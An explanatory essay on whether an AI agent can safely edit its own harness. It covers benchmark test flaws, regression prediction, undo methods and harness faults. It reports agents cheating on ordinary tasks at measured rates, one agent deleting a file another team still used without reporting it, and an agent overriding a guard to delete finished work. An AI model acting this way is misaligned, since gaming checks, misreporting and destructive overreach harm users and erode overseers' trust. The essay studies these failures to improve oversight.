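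In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required one particular implementation. For example, one set of tests imported a function named get_annotation, which wasn't mentioned in the task description, so a correct fix without a function of that name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. The flawed tasks make up about 16% of the full benchmark, and there may be more among the tasks that OpenAI didn't audit. METR's small check found a wrongly rejected patch in only one of 27 issues, but OpenAI had deliberately chosen tasks that a strong model kept failing.

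OpenAI's other reason was that models had seen the answers in training. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the human fix or detailed wording from some tasks. In one case, the tests required a parameter named edit_only that the task description did not mention, and GPT-5.2 recalled it from Django's release notes. A model that knows such details can fit its change to hidden tests without seeing them. This is less of a danger for an agent whose harness and tests have never been public.

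OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. For 9.4% of the tasks, the problem reviewers chose most often was that the tests let incomplete fixes pass. If specialists find it this hard to write fair tests for a public benchmark, one company's tests for its own harness probably have similar faults.

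### How often agents cheat

Unlike an agent that makes an honest mistake, one that cheats to pass may look for whatever the tests fail to check. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheats on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up storage space. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

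Cheating rates vary widely between models. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists Grok 4.7 at 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8%.

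The cheating rate also depends on the scenarios. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 11% of the time on CheatBench, a test from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, though it was again among the more honest models. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured cheating on cybersecurity tests and treats its figures as lower bounds, because the model that searched the records may have missed some cheating. These numbers suggest that choosing a different base model can change the risk by a factor of ten or more, but they are not forecasts for self-modification.

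Even a low rate of cheating matters over many edits. Hope, the long-running copy of Ouroboros, recorded 1,522 reviewed attempts to edit itself. If every attempt had offered a similar opportunity to cheat, a 0.8% rate would mean about 12 cheats and a 4.1% rate about 62. An admission gate can also increase the proportion of cheats. If 4 of 100 proposed edits are cheats and all 4 pass, but only half of the 96 honest edits pass, the gate admits 52 edits, nearly 8% of which are cheats.

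### Hidden, differential and independently written tests

Advocates of testing reply that these are reasons to test better. One remedy is to hide some tests from the agent, so that it can't fit its change to them. For example, about a third of the Darwin Gödel Machine's apparent gain on Polyglot did not carry over to tasks outside the search. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private for a similar reason. Hidden tests lose some of their value with repeated use, and they can still have gaps.

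Differential testing can find some of those gaps. It runs two versions of a program on the same inputs and looks for differences, so nobody has to write the right answer in advance. Wang and colleagues built PatchDiff, a tool that compares an agent's patch with the human fix. The tool traces which functions lead to the changed code, selects up to ten, and prompts a language model to write tests that pass with one version and fail with the other.

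In one case, the mathematics library SymPy wrongly reported an error about imaginary coordinates when its evaluation setting was off. The agent disabled the check whenever the setting was off, and its patch passed the tests. PatchDiff then generated a test with a coordinate that really was imaginary. The human-written patch rejected the coordinate, but the agent's patch accepted it.

PatchDiff found differences in 29.6% of the patches that had passed. Wang and colleagues examined 77 of these patches, judged 28.6% to be certainly wrong, and estimated from this that 11% of all passing patches are wrong. PatchDiff therefore greatly narrows the search, but most of the differences it finds are not clear errors, and someone has to judge them. Comparing the old and new trim_history() would likewise flag every long conversation, so it is better to compare the safety filter's decisions, as in a shadow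 run.

A test that an agent writes for its own patch may be based on the same misunderstanding as the patch. Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, reduce this problem by running each new test both with and without the patch. A test that passes both times doesn't count in the patch's favour, because its result doesn't depend on the patch. A search built on this rule solved 52.8% of SWE-bench Verified in about half as many steps as an agent that made eight separate attempts, which solved 46.8%. The search also varied where and how it edited the code, so the rule may not explain all of the improvement. The rule also helps only with tests of new behaviour, since a regression test should pass both times.

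Mohsin and colleagues then trained a model to write tests that reject faulty versions of a patch. On a collection of correct and incorrect patches, the share of accepted patches that were correct rose from 26.8% to 41.7%, so more than half were still wrong. That share depends on how many wrong patches the collection contained, but tests this weak could not be the only check before a change is admitted.

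The largest measured improvement comes from aiming independent tests at likely mistakes. An earlier tool, UTBoost, used language models to write additional tests and strengthened the tests for only 10 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Yu and colleagues targeted lines that no test had reached and wrong fixes that still passed the existing tests, and strengthened the tests for 251 tasks. But their method starts from a correct human fix, which an agent rewriting its own harness does not have.

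## Can a system foresee what its change will break?

An agent that has no correct version to compare its edit with must decide which behaviour to check, and to choose well it needs some idea of what the edit might break. People who want a proof or a dependency map before each change assume that the system making the change can work this out. The evidence so far suggests that agents predict what an edit will fix much better than what it will damage.

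### Prediction as a test of understanding

An agent can fluently explain code it has misread, so explanations are a poor measure of understanding. Predictions are easier to score. Before the edit, the agent lists what it expects the change to fix and to damage, and afterwards someone compares the lists with what happened. An agent that understood the harness would have predicted that the new trim_history() would save tokens and damage the safety filter, whereas the agent in the example could have predicted only the saving.

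Precision and recall measure how well an agent predicts what its edit will break. Precision is the share of predicted breakages that happen, and recall is the share of actual breakages that the agent predicted. Suppose an agent lists five features as at risk and the edit breaks four, two of which were on the list. Precision is 2/5, or 40%, and recall is 2/4, or 50%. Both measures are needed because an agent could get perfect recall by listing every feature.

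Hasanov, Sibat and colleagues argue in *The Path Not Taken* (2026) that a test of understanding code should also run in reverse. Their benchmark, DexBench, has 445 pairs of questions. One question in each pair asks what a program does with a given input, and the other asks how to change the input to make the program behave in a specified way. For trim_history(), the reverse question would be which conversation makes the function drop the agent's rules. An agent that could answer it could also write the test missing from the suite.

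### How Agentic Harness Engineering works

*Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which every edit to a harness comes with a prediction. One agent attempts tasks, another analyses the results, and a third, the editor, rewrites the first agent's harness. All three use GPT-5.4 as their base model. The editor's harness stays fixed, so this counts as self-modification only if one treats the three agents as a single system.

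The task agent started with one tool, for running shell commands. The editor may change seven kinds of component, which the harness keeps in separate files: the system prompt, tool descriptions, tool code, middleware (code that runs before or after calls to the model or a tool), skills, sub-agents and long-term memory. It cannot write to the scoring program, the logs or the model's settings. Each round has five steps:

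1. The task agent attempts each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2 twice.
2. The loop compares the results with the predictions from the previous round and undoes edits that failed.
3. The analysing agent writes a report on each task, including the root cause of any failure.
4. The editor reads the reports and changes the harness, saving each change as a separate commit.
5. For each change, the editor adds an entry to a change manifest.

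A manifest entry lists the files that changed, the type of failure the edit addresses, the tasks it should fix and the tasks it puts at risk. The editor also has to explain choices such as using a tool instead of a prompt. Separate commits let the loop undo one edit and keep the others.

In one task, the agent correctly produced the required image file, checked it, and then deleted it while tidying up. The editor added a guard to the shell tool that records which files passed a final check and blocks commands that would delete them. The agent then succeeded in both attempts. But the agent could override the guard, and in another task it did so to delete a web page it had just set up correctly. By then the overall score had fallen from 75.8% to 73.0%. The editor kept the guard but removed the override for such deletions, and the next version had the best score of the run.

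Ten rounds took about 32 hours and raised the success rate from 69.7% to 77.0%, while Codex scored 71.9%. The 77.0% is probably a little high, because it is the best of several scores on the same tasks that guided the search. On SWE-bench Verified, which played no part in the search, the success rate rose only from 75.2% to 75.6%, though the agent used 12% fewer tokens. The new harness also raised the Terminal-Bench scores of models from three other families by 5.1 to 10.1 percentage points, so the improvements were not specific to GPT-5.4.

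### Fixes foreseen, regressions missed

Lin and colleagues scored the editor's predictions over nine rounds and compared them with random guesses:

| What the editor predicted | Precision | Precision by chance | Recall | Recall by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks its edits would fix | 33.7% | 6.5% | 51.4% | 10.6% |
| Tasks its edits would break | 11.8% | 5.6% | 11.1% | 5.4% |

The editor's predictions of fixes were about five times as good as chance, and its predictions of regressions about twice as good. The factor of two is uncertain because the counts are small. The editor named 43 tasks as at risk, and 5 of them broke. Another 40 tasks that it had not named also broke, so it predicted 5 of the 45 regressions. Random guessing would typically have found two or three, and five or more about one time in ten.

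The editor predicts fixes better than regressions because it begins with a failed task and designs an edit for it. It can then predict a fix by restating its plan. To predict a regression, it has to work out which successful tasks rely on the behaviour it is about to change, and a failure report contains little about that. The editor also failed to predict some fixes. General rules that it added to the system prompt fixed a database-recovery task that it had not listed.

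Unforeseen regressions also make the rollback less effective. The loop evaluates each edit by comparing the edit's two lists with the results, and an unforeseen regression is on neither list. Such a regression lowers the overall score, but the comparison doesn't identify the edit that caused it.

Some of the 45 regressions may have been impossible to foresee. If the agent solves a task about half the time, it can succeed twice in one round and fail twice in the next even if the harness hasn't changed. The editor also had to predict benchmark results rather than the behaviour of code, so it might have predicted exactly what its new middleware would do and still missed which of the 89 tasks would regress. The figures come from a single campaign with one base model, which is no longer among the strongest.

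### Edits that help alone but interfere together

An agent that correctly predicts the effect of each edit can still be wrong about several edits together. Lin and colleagues put four parts of the evolved harness into the original one, one at a time:

| Harness | All 89 tasks | Change in points | 30 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.7% | | 51.7% |
| With the new memory only | 75.3% | +5.6 | 63.3% |
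| With the new tools only | 73.0% | +3.3 | 46.7% |
| With the new middleware only | 71.9% | +2.2 | 50.0% |
| With the new system prompt only | 67.4% | −2.3 | 46.7% |
| Full evolved harness | 77.0% | +7.3 | 53.3% |

Tested separately, the three parts that helped gained a total of 11.1 points and the new prompt lost 2.3, for a net gain of 8.8. The full harness, which combines all four, gained 7.3. The gap of 1.5 points may reflect interference between the changes, but it is equivalent to little more than one task.

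The hard tasks provide better evidence. On these, the new memory alone scored 63.3%, ten points more than the full harness. Lin and colleagues explain that the memory, middleware and prompt all lead the agent to recheck its work before finishing. One extra check catches mistakes, but several use up the limited time on long tasks. Ten points is only three tasks out of 30, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the mechanism is plausible and would be hard to spot by examining any one edit alone.

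The number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of parts. A harness with 20 parts has 190 pairs of parts that could interact, and an agent that reads only the part it is editing will consider none of them.

### How well models predict what code does

Agents might miss regressions because their base models cannot follow what code does. In *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026) gave models 400 cases drawn from 371 Python and C++ programs and asked them to predict the exact output without running anything. GPT-5.6 Sol at high reasoning effort was right in 93.0% of cases with a short run, and in 77.0% when a different input made the same program run longer. Accuracy fell to about 65% on questions about the values of variables inside a loop or just after it.

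The same model did much worse with minimal reasoning, scoring 46.2% on short runs and about 10% on variables. On 120 questions about one routine from a widely used Python library, the best model got 6 right and the others got none.

An agent can usually run code, so it seldom needs to trace a thousand steps unaided. But it needs some idea of how the code works to choose which case to run.

Another way to test whether a model understands a program is to rewrite the program without changing what it does. A model that follows the logic should still predict the same output. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) renamed variables in short Python functions or restructured the code, for example by turning one kind of loop into another. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 99.2% to about 76% with either change. Gemini 3 Pro's fell only to 98.4% with new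 names and 95.8% with new structure, so not all strong models share this weakness.

They also tried 11 inputs for each function and counted the functions for which a model got all 11 right. GPT-5.2 got all 11 right for 56% of the functions, and Gemini 3 Pro for 97%. An agent that edits a function needs this kind of reliability because the fault in trim_history(), for example, appears only with some inputs.

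The wording of the question also affected the results. GPT-5.2 correctly predicted 15% of the errors that would stop a program, but 81% when the prompt mentioned that errors were possible. Spiess and colleagues used the models' default settings, and GPT-5.2 might have done better with more reasoning.

Smaller models depend much more on how code is written. *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?* (2025) tested six of them. Unrolling loops, which means writing out the repeated steps one after another, lowered Qwen2.5-Coder's accuracy from 59.6% to 16.1%. Renaming variables did not lower the accuracy of any of the six.

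Most of these programs are small and self-contained. Correctly predicting the output of trim_history() for every possible conversation would not reveal that the safety filter relies on the first message. Judging larger pieces of work seems harder. When Cuadron and Gupta asked agents whether a finished implementation was correct, the agents were right 53% of the time, barely better than a coin flip.

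### Training systems to predict damage

Training can improve a system's foresight. *ANTE* (Ge, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to write a forecast before every action, including whether the next check would pass and whether to trust the forecast. The program then ran the action and scored the forecast. An agent that trusted its forecast received a reward if it was right and a penalty if it was wrong, while an agent that declined to trust it received a small fixed penalty. The largest model's share of correct forecasts rose from 44% to 69% during training. That model solved 57.2% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.0% for a model with similar training but no forecasts.

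69% is still modest, because a check that gives a clear result can only pass or fail. The forecast also covers only the check the agent is about to run, not what else an edit might break.

In *Software World Models*, Su, Hu and colleagues (2026) train for that task more directly. They use the term "blast set" for the components that a change will break. They changed test systems many times, recorded what broke, and trained a small language model on the results. On real software libraries that were not in the training data, the model identified 27.6% of the affected components before this training and 49.9% after it.

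A static dependency map, similar to the one Alonso and colleagues gave their agents, did better than the trained model on links the map contained, and the model did better on links the map had missed. The filter's link to trim_history() through a configuration file is of the second kind, which remains very hard to predict. On real libraries, the model scored 0.198 and the map 0.137 on F1, a combined measure of precision and recall with a maximum of 1.

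A system may be able to predict what a change will break without reading the code. *A Learning Algorithm for Change Impact Prediction* (2015) describes a program that learned from the effects of past changes to predict which software tests a new change would break, with 74% precision and 85% recall. These figures are not comparable with the editor's 11%, because software tests are much more closely tied to particular pieces of code than benchmark tasks are. But they suggest that an agent could learn a good deal from a record of its own regressions.

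### How well engineers predict

It would be unfair to demand that an AI system have foresight that human engineers lack. Jørgensen and Sjøberg studied 54 software maintainers at a Norwegian company. The most experienced were no better than the others at predicting maintenance problems, and a simple one-variable model predicted them better than the maintainers did. Beyond a moderate level, more general experience did not reduce the number of major surprises, but more experience with the particular application did.

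Knowing the application helped, which fits Naur's view of programming. But the study did not ask people to list which features a change would break, so it cannot show whether they would do this better than the editor in Agentic Harness Engineering.

Engineers who work on safety-critical software compensate by taking time to analyse what a change could affect. *Practitioners' Perspectives on Change Impact Analysis for Safety-Critical Software* (2016), based on interviews with 14 engineers at one company, estimates that developers there did about one formal impact analysis a week and spent one to two hours on each. At that pace, a person would need roughly 10 to 19 hours to analyse the edits that Hope attempts in a day.

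### Whether to check afterwards or wait

People who favour runtime checks see poor foresight as their best argument, because if an agent cannot predict what an edit will break, someone has to run the changed system to find out. In Agentic Harness Engineering, all 40 unforeseen regressions showed up when the agent attempted the tasks again. Replay likewise exposed the 211 harmful fixes that the Self-Healing Harness rejected. Outside feedback also helps with repairs. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiments, agents fixed between a tenth and a third of their mistakes when told only that verification had failed, and between a quarter and a half when also told which test had failed.

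Others conclude from the same evidence that consequential edits should wait. A regression on a benchmark means one failed task, but the fault in trim_history() first became visible when a customer lost files. Fu and colleagues argue that developers should treat harness edits like code changes to a safety-critical system, partly because the edits affect how the agent behaves from then on. They also ask for causal evidence of why an edit helped, which a higher score alone does not provide.

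Checking afterwards is reasonable when the damage would be small or reversible; otherwise, so is waiting to make the edit. It is hard to know which case applies, and an agent that misses 40 of 45 regressions should not decide from its own forecast. It would be safer to classify edits by the worst thing the affected code could allow, such as deleting files or spending money. If nobody knows what the code affects, the edit should count as consequential.

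A decision rule from Su and colleagues helps to show how much foresight a system needs. Let β be the probability that a change breaks a component. Checking the component costs c_chk, adapting it in advance costs c_act, and leaving it broken costs c_dmg. A check is worthwhile if

c_chk + β × c_act < min(c_act, β × c_dmg)

The left side is the expected cost of checking first and adapting the component only if necessary. The right side is the expected cost of adapting it without a check or of doing nothing, whichever is lower. Suppose a check costs $5, adapting the component costs $100 and a broken safety filter costs $10,000. The check is then worthwhile for any probability of breakage between about 0.05% and 95%, so even a very rough forecast is enough. Su and colleagues found that cheap checks of every component could lead to better decisions than their trained predictor.

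The rule fails if the agent never considers the component, because the agent then treats β as zero and skips the check, as it did with the safety filter. Developers can prevent this by setting a minimum value of β for components whose failure would be serious, whatever the agent predicts.

Agents could also earn permission to make consequential edits by building a record of accurately predicting what their changes will break. By the 3/n rule, to support the claim that it misses fewer than about one in ten regressions, an agent would have to foresee 30 in a row without listing nearly everything as at risk. Developers could collect those cases in a sandbox, where a wrong prediction does little harm.

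## Can a bad change be caught and undone in time?

An edit whose effects nobody foresaw may still be acceptable if someone notices the harm soon and can reverse it. Runtime validation can replace understanding the edit in advance only when both conditions hold. Reversal may require more than putting back an old file, which takes seconds. A change to a harness may also overwrite settings, reorder processing steps, create files or open network connections, and an undo has to deal with all of these.

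### How EvoUndo tests an undo

Sah, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *EvoUndo*, propose that a harness should admit a change only after testing a way to undo it. The test records whatever the change will overwrite, applies the change, runs the undo and compares the result with the original state. In symbols, the undo produces

ŝ = u(m(s), w(s), r)

Here s is the original state, m(s) is the state after the change, w(s) is the record, r lists anything the change opened, such as a network connection, and u is the undo. The change passes if the restored state ŝ matches s except in details such as timestamps.

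The record is necessary because a change can destroy information. Suppose the agent raises the harness's timeout for tool responses from 30 seconds to 60. The new state contains only the 60, not the 30 needed to undo the change. The record therefore has to contain the old value or note that there wasn't one. If the harness had no timeout setting before, the undo should delete the setting.

An undo that always set the timeout to 30 would work in the harness where the agent devised it but fail in one where the timeout had been 45. Sah and colleagues therefore repeat the test in many simulated states. In their main experiment, an undo first had to work in all 10 states used for feedback. It then had to work in at least 19 of 20 similar states that the model had not seen, and in at least 19 of 20 states with unfamiliar features, such as a network port that another program was already using.

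### Why many undos fail

Sah and colleagues gave a model 600 tasks that each called for a change to a simulated harness. The change did what the task asked in 478 cases, but 197 of those changes (41%) failed the recovery check because the model's undo could not reliably reverse them. None of the failures came from the 100 tasks about simple settings like the timeout, while 75 came from the 100 tasks about middleware, where the order of the steps matters.

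Sah and colleagues tried ordinary repair, describing the fault to the model in four different styles and allowing up to four attempts each time, but this rescued none of the 197 cases. Asking for a fresh undo without any feedback rescued six.

They then checked whether the undos were possible, using a program that builds an undo by reversing the steps of the change, starting with the last. The model had been working with a small set of undo operations, which covered settings, prompts, tools and the choice of base model. With this set, the program could undo only 48 of the 197 changes. With a richer set that could also restore ordered lists, files and network connections, the program could undo 191 and the model managed 180.

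Most of the failures therefore came from missing operations. Developers can address this by building the operations in advance and refusing changes to any part of the harness that lacks them. Poor feedback explained most of the rest. Of the 48 changes that the small set could undo, the model undid 38 when the feedback listed exactly which parts of the state were still wrong, up from none.

On 300 new tasks, Sah and colleagues varied the number of states in which they tested an undo before approving it. With 2 states, 16.8% of the approvals were mistaken, and with 20 they found none. The stricter test also rejected some good undos, and the share of tasks with a successful rescue fell from 49.7% to 35.0%.

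### Saved copies and rewritten undos

Saving and restoring only the values that a change had affected worked better than EvoUndo wherever Sah and colleagues compared the two. They made two changes to the harness in turn and tried to undo only the first. Restoring a snapshot of the whole harness failed all 300 times because it also erased the second change. When the second change was to a different part of the harness, restoring only the affected values worked all 300 times and EvoUndo worked 243 times. When it was to the same part, they worked 159 and 131 times. EvoUndo never worked in a case where restoring the affected values failed. Sah and colleagues intend EvoUndo for state that a program can't simply save and write back, but they have not shown that it does better there.

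Wang and Qi (2026), in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, also found that restoring a saved copy worked better than having a model write an undo. They edited the system prompt of an airline's customer-service agent and then put the old prompt back. The restored agent had the same result as the original on 95% of the test tasks. Two runs of the original agent also matched on 95%, so the restoration was as good as they could measure. They then asked a model to write an undo without seeing the old prompt. Its three attempts matched the original on 75%, 83% and 90% of tasks, compared with 98% for two runs of the original on those tasks.

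Wang and Qi conclude that a change may go live without human approval only if the platform has kept the old version and has measured how well its automated judge agrees with a trusted one. Keeping the old version is easy for code and prompts. But the rule concerns only whether the agent can return to its old behaviour. The edit to trim_history() would therefore qualify if the judge were good enough, even though restoring the old code would not bring back the deleted files.

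### Effects outside the harness

EvoUndo's simulated states contain only the harness. The test therefore doesn't cover messages the agent has sent, data it has deleted elsewhere or requests it has made to other companies' services. Sah and colleagues acknowledge that irreversible effects need to be compensated for rather than undone.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) lists three requirements for exact restoration. A complete record of the earlier state must exist, whoever performs the undo must be able to write that state back without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the changed state. A deleted customer file fails the first requirement if nobody has a copy, and the second if only the customer has one. An email fails the third once someone reads it, even if the agent can delete it afterwards.

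Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools that agents can use on a five-level scale of how hard their effects are to reverse. They put 203 tools above the lowest level, and 115 of those at the highest, which includes anything that delivers content to outsiders. The ratings are drafts, and when Sufi reviewed 148 of them with an AI's help, 75 stayed the same and 67 moved to a more cautious level. Some of the differences came from assumptions about who might have seen a change, so careful reviewers could easily disagree about whether an action is reversible.

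Some undo procedures that looked safe lost information when tested. Restoring a saved file brought back the original text but erased what a colleague had written since. The usual way to undo a commit in Git, the version-control program, restored the files but lost the record that a merge was in progress.

An agent can also build on a bad state before anyone corrects it. Suppose that while the faulty trim_history() was running, the agent saved a note that customers don't mind losing old files. Restoring the function would leave the note in memory. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends that rollback cover whatever the agent derived from the bad state, including memories and summaries, but notes that rollback can only undo items that somebody has found. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends rehearsing the whole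 recovery, including any conversion of stored memory, and identifying irreversible effects before enabling a change.

A harness can limit the reach of actions it cannot undo. In L3M, the harness written in Lean, Eisenach and colleagues declare in advance how far the harness can reverse each kind of action. The harness saves a file's old contents before a tool writes to the file, so it can restore them. It cannot take back a web request or code sent to another server, so it lets the agent contact only the servers named in its permission.

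### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, a faulty software change at the US stockbroker Knight Capital led to a loss of more than $460 million after about 45 minutes of trading. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), describes what happened.

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges. It still contained code called Power Peg, which the company had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally stopped sending orders once it had traded all the shares a customer wanted. In 2005 Knight moved the function that counted those shares to another part of the program. This broke Power Peg's ability to stop, but Knight did not retest the code.

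In July 2012 Knight added code for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The developers planned to delete the old Power Peg code and reused the flag that had once switched it on. Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers and nobody checked. The exchange's programme began only on 1 August, so the staged installation gave no warning of how the missed server would handle the new orders.

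When those orders arrived, the flag activated Power Peg on the eighth server. Power Peg kept sending orders long after it had filled the customers' requests. Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders.

From about 8:01 that morning, before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". The emails were not designed as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The limit was not connected to anything that could stop the orders, and Knight had no procedure for shutting the router down.

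Engineers looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. This made matters worse because those servers still had Power Peg, the old code, which had been harmless only while no orders used the flag. Incoming orders with the flag now activated it there too. A test like EvoUndo's, which compares a system's own state before and after, would have passed this rollback.

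Knight's staff noticed the problem quickly but did not understand it. They needed to understand it to roll back safely, but not to stop the router. The SEC noted that Knight lacked a control to compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Such a control could have cut off trading without anyone knowing that Power Peg existed. Ouroboros's external stop command can also be used before anyone understands the fault.

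In July 2025, an update to the chatbot Grok unexpectedly brought back old instructions that changed how it interpreted users' posts. The update was live for 16 hours before the chatbot went offline, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

### Harness faults that lasted for weeks

Faults in coding agents are usually less dramatic than Knight's and can last much longer. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced users' complaints to three changes in the harness. Anthropic does not say whether Claude or a person wrote these changes, so they are better evidence about detecting faults than about self-modification.

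One of the changes closely resembles the invented edit to trim_history(). When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to discard the model's older reasoning once to save money. A bug made it do so on every later turn as well. Claude kept working without the reasoning behind its earlier choices, and users noticed that it was forgetful and repeated itself.

The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated change to the display hid it in most of the sessions where staff might have seen it. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

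OpenAI's Codex had a fault that lasted longer. A security measure that shipped on 1 October 2025 removed certain settings before the program started, including one that other software uses to find its libraries. On some computers, tools that Codex launched then fell back on much slower code without any error message. The developer who traced the fault, johnzfitch on GitHub, measured one calculation at 2.71 seconds with the fault and 0.239 seconds without it, as reported in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*. OpenAI merged a fix on 9 January 2026. In the accompanying note, the company said it had added the measure as a sensible precaution, not in response to a known security problem.

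| Change | Time from release to fix or reversal | What exposed the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Codex removes library settings | 100 days | An outside developer's investigation |
| Claude Code reasons less by default | 34 days | Users' complaints |
| Claude Code keeps discarding its reasoning | 15 days | Users' reports |
| Claude Code limits the length of its replies | 4 days | Broader tests during the investigation |

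Detection took only part of the 34 days. Anthropic knew from its own tests that less reasoning would slightly lower quality, and it tried making the setting easier to change before giving in to users. The other three changes had effects the developers had not expected.

OpenAI was looking for faults while the Codex fault was live. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025), an earlier report with an almost identical title, describes a week in which a dedicated OpenAI team investigated complaints that Codex had got worse. The company's main product metrics had shown no problem. The team tested every version of the command-line program from 0.40 onwards, including 0.43, the first faulty release, and found no difference in performance. It fixed several smaller faults but found no single large cause. The tests probably could not have revealed the missing settings unless they were run on computers that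 needed those settings.

Users are better placed to notice such faults, but they may misjudge the cause. Stella Laurenzo, who directs AI at the chipmaker AMD, analysed more than 6,800 Claude Code sessions and reported a decline since about February, according to TechRadar's *AMD AI head slams Anthropic's coding tool after months of frustration* (2026). She linked it to a setting that hid the model's reasoning, but Anthropic replied that the setting affected only the display. The decline she described began before the first of the three changes, so those changes may not account for all of it.

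Understanding the code might have helped catch the bug at the start. Anthropic later asked two models to review the change that contained the reasoning bug. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code repositories, but Opus 4.6 did not find it. The change was already known to be faulty, so the test doesn't show how many false alarms Opus 4.7 would raise in ordinary use. But a review takes far less time than the 15 days that users had the bug.

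### Why monitors miss harm

A change can affect many users but leave average performance almost the same. Wang and Qi tested three approved prompt edits on 50 tasks each. The edits changed the outcome of 17% of tasks beyond normal variation, but the overall success rate barely changed because 20 tasks went from success to failure and 18 went the other way. A monitor would have to track particular tasks or groups of users to detect the damage.

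A monitor can also stop working without any sign. Wang and Qi's company used a language model to judge whether training datasets were varied enough, partly by checking whether a few tasks supplied most of the examples. In the setting the company actually used, the judge gave a score of 0.250 in all 40 runs, however unbalanced the data were. To catch such failures, Wang and Qi recommend removing the property a judge is supposed to measure and checking that the score changes. The developers of the invented harness could do the same by withholding the rules from the safety filter in a sandbox and confirming that an alarm goes off.

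Even a good monitor may catch a rare and serious fault too late. If the new trim_history() led to one unauthorised deletion every ten days on average, a fault that lasted 15 days, like the Claude Code bug, would cause 1.5 deletions, and one that lasted 100 days would cause ten. A gradual release would make the deletions rarer, but if the developers learn about the fault only from a deletion, at least one customer has to lose files before they can react.

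Delay also makes a bad change harder to undo. At the pace of Hope, the long-running copy of Ouroboros, a fault found after 15 days would have been followed by about 100 other changes, some of which would probably affect the same part of the harness. When later changes did affect the same part, even the best method in Sah and colleagues' comparison failed nearly half the time.

### Which changes suit runtime checking

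Runtime checking suits a change whose effects are contained, observable, quickly visible and reversible. The table applies these conditions to four possible edits.

| Edit | Contained | Observable | Quickly visible | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new colour scheme | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A faster code search that only reads files | Yes, if permissions prevent writing | Yes, by comparing its results with the old tool's | Usually | Yes |
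| A new format for the agent's stored notes | No, every later run may read them | Partly | Not until a run needs an old note | Only if the harness can convert the notes back |
| The new trim_history() | No, the safety filter uses it | Only if someone monitors the filter | No, it takes a long conversation | The code is, but the deleted files are not |

Containment is the hardest of the four to judge, because it seems to require the understanding that runtime checking was meant to replace. For example, Anthropic's limits on the length of Claude's replies seemed to affect only style, but they made the code Claude wrote worse. Permissions can contain a change without that understanding. A search tool without write permission can't delete a file, whatever its code does, although it could still mislead the agent with wrong results.

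Developers can also change the system around an edit so that the edit meets the conditions. If the invented harness moved files to a recovery folder for 30 days instead of deleting them, the damage from the new trim_history() could be undone, provided someone noticed the fault and restored the files within that time. Thirty days would have been long enough for the Claude Code faults that lasted 4 and 15 days, but not for files lost at the start of a fault that lasted 34 or 100 days.

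## Does safety hold over a long series of changes?

An agent that edits itself for months gives its admission gate many chances to make a mistake. Suppose the gate wrongly accepts 5% of the harmful changes that reach it. If 100 harmful changes reach it and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one is

1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4%

and on average it will accept five. To keep that chance below 5%, the gate could accept only about one harmful change in 2,000. A hundred harmful proposals is a plausible number for an agent like Hope, which attempted 1,522 edits to itself in 161 days.

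Many self-improving agents use a much weaker gate that keeps any change that raises the score on a small, fixed set of tasks. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) compares such an agent to a researcher who tests many hypotheses on one dataset and believes whatever looks significant. In the experiments, small Qwen models edited their own system prompts, and the gate scored every edit on the same 40 problems. When no real improvement was available, the gate still accepted 13 to 21 changes per run. On 120 new problems, 72% to 100% of these changes did not help, and the weakest model's accuracy fell by 4.9 points.

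### An error budget for an endless series

One remedy is to make each test stricter, so that the risks of all the tests together stay below a fixed total. If an agent will propose exactly 100 changes, developers can allow each test a 0.05/100 chance of a wrong acceptance. An agent with no planned end needs allowances that go on for ever but have a finite sum. The sum of 1/k² over all whole numbers k is π²/6, so developers can give the k-th test the allowance

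α_k = 0.05 × 6/(π²k²)

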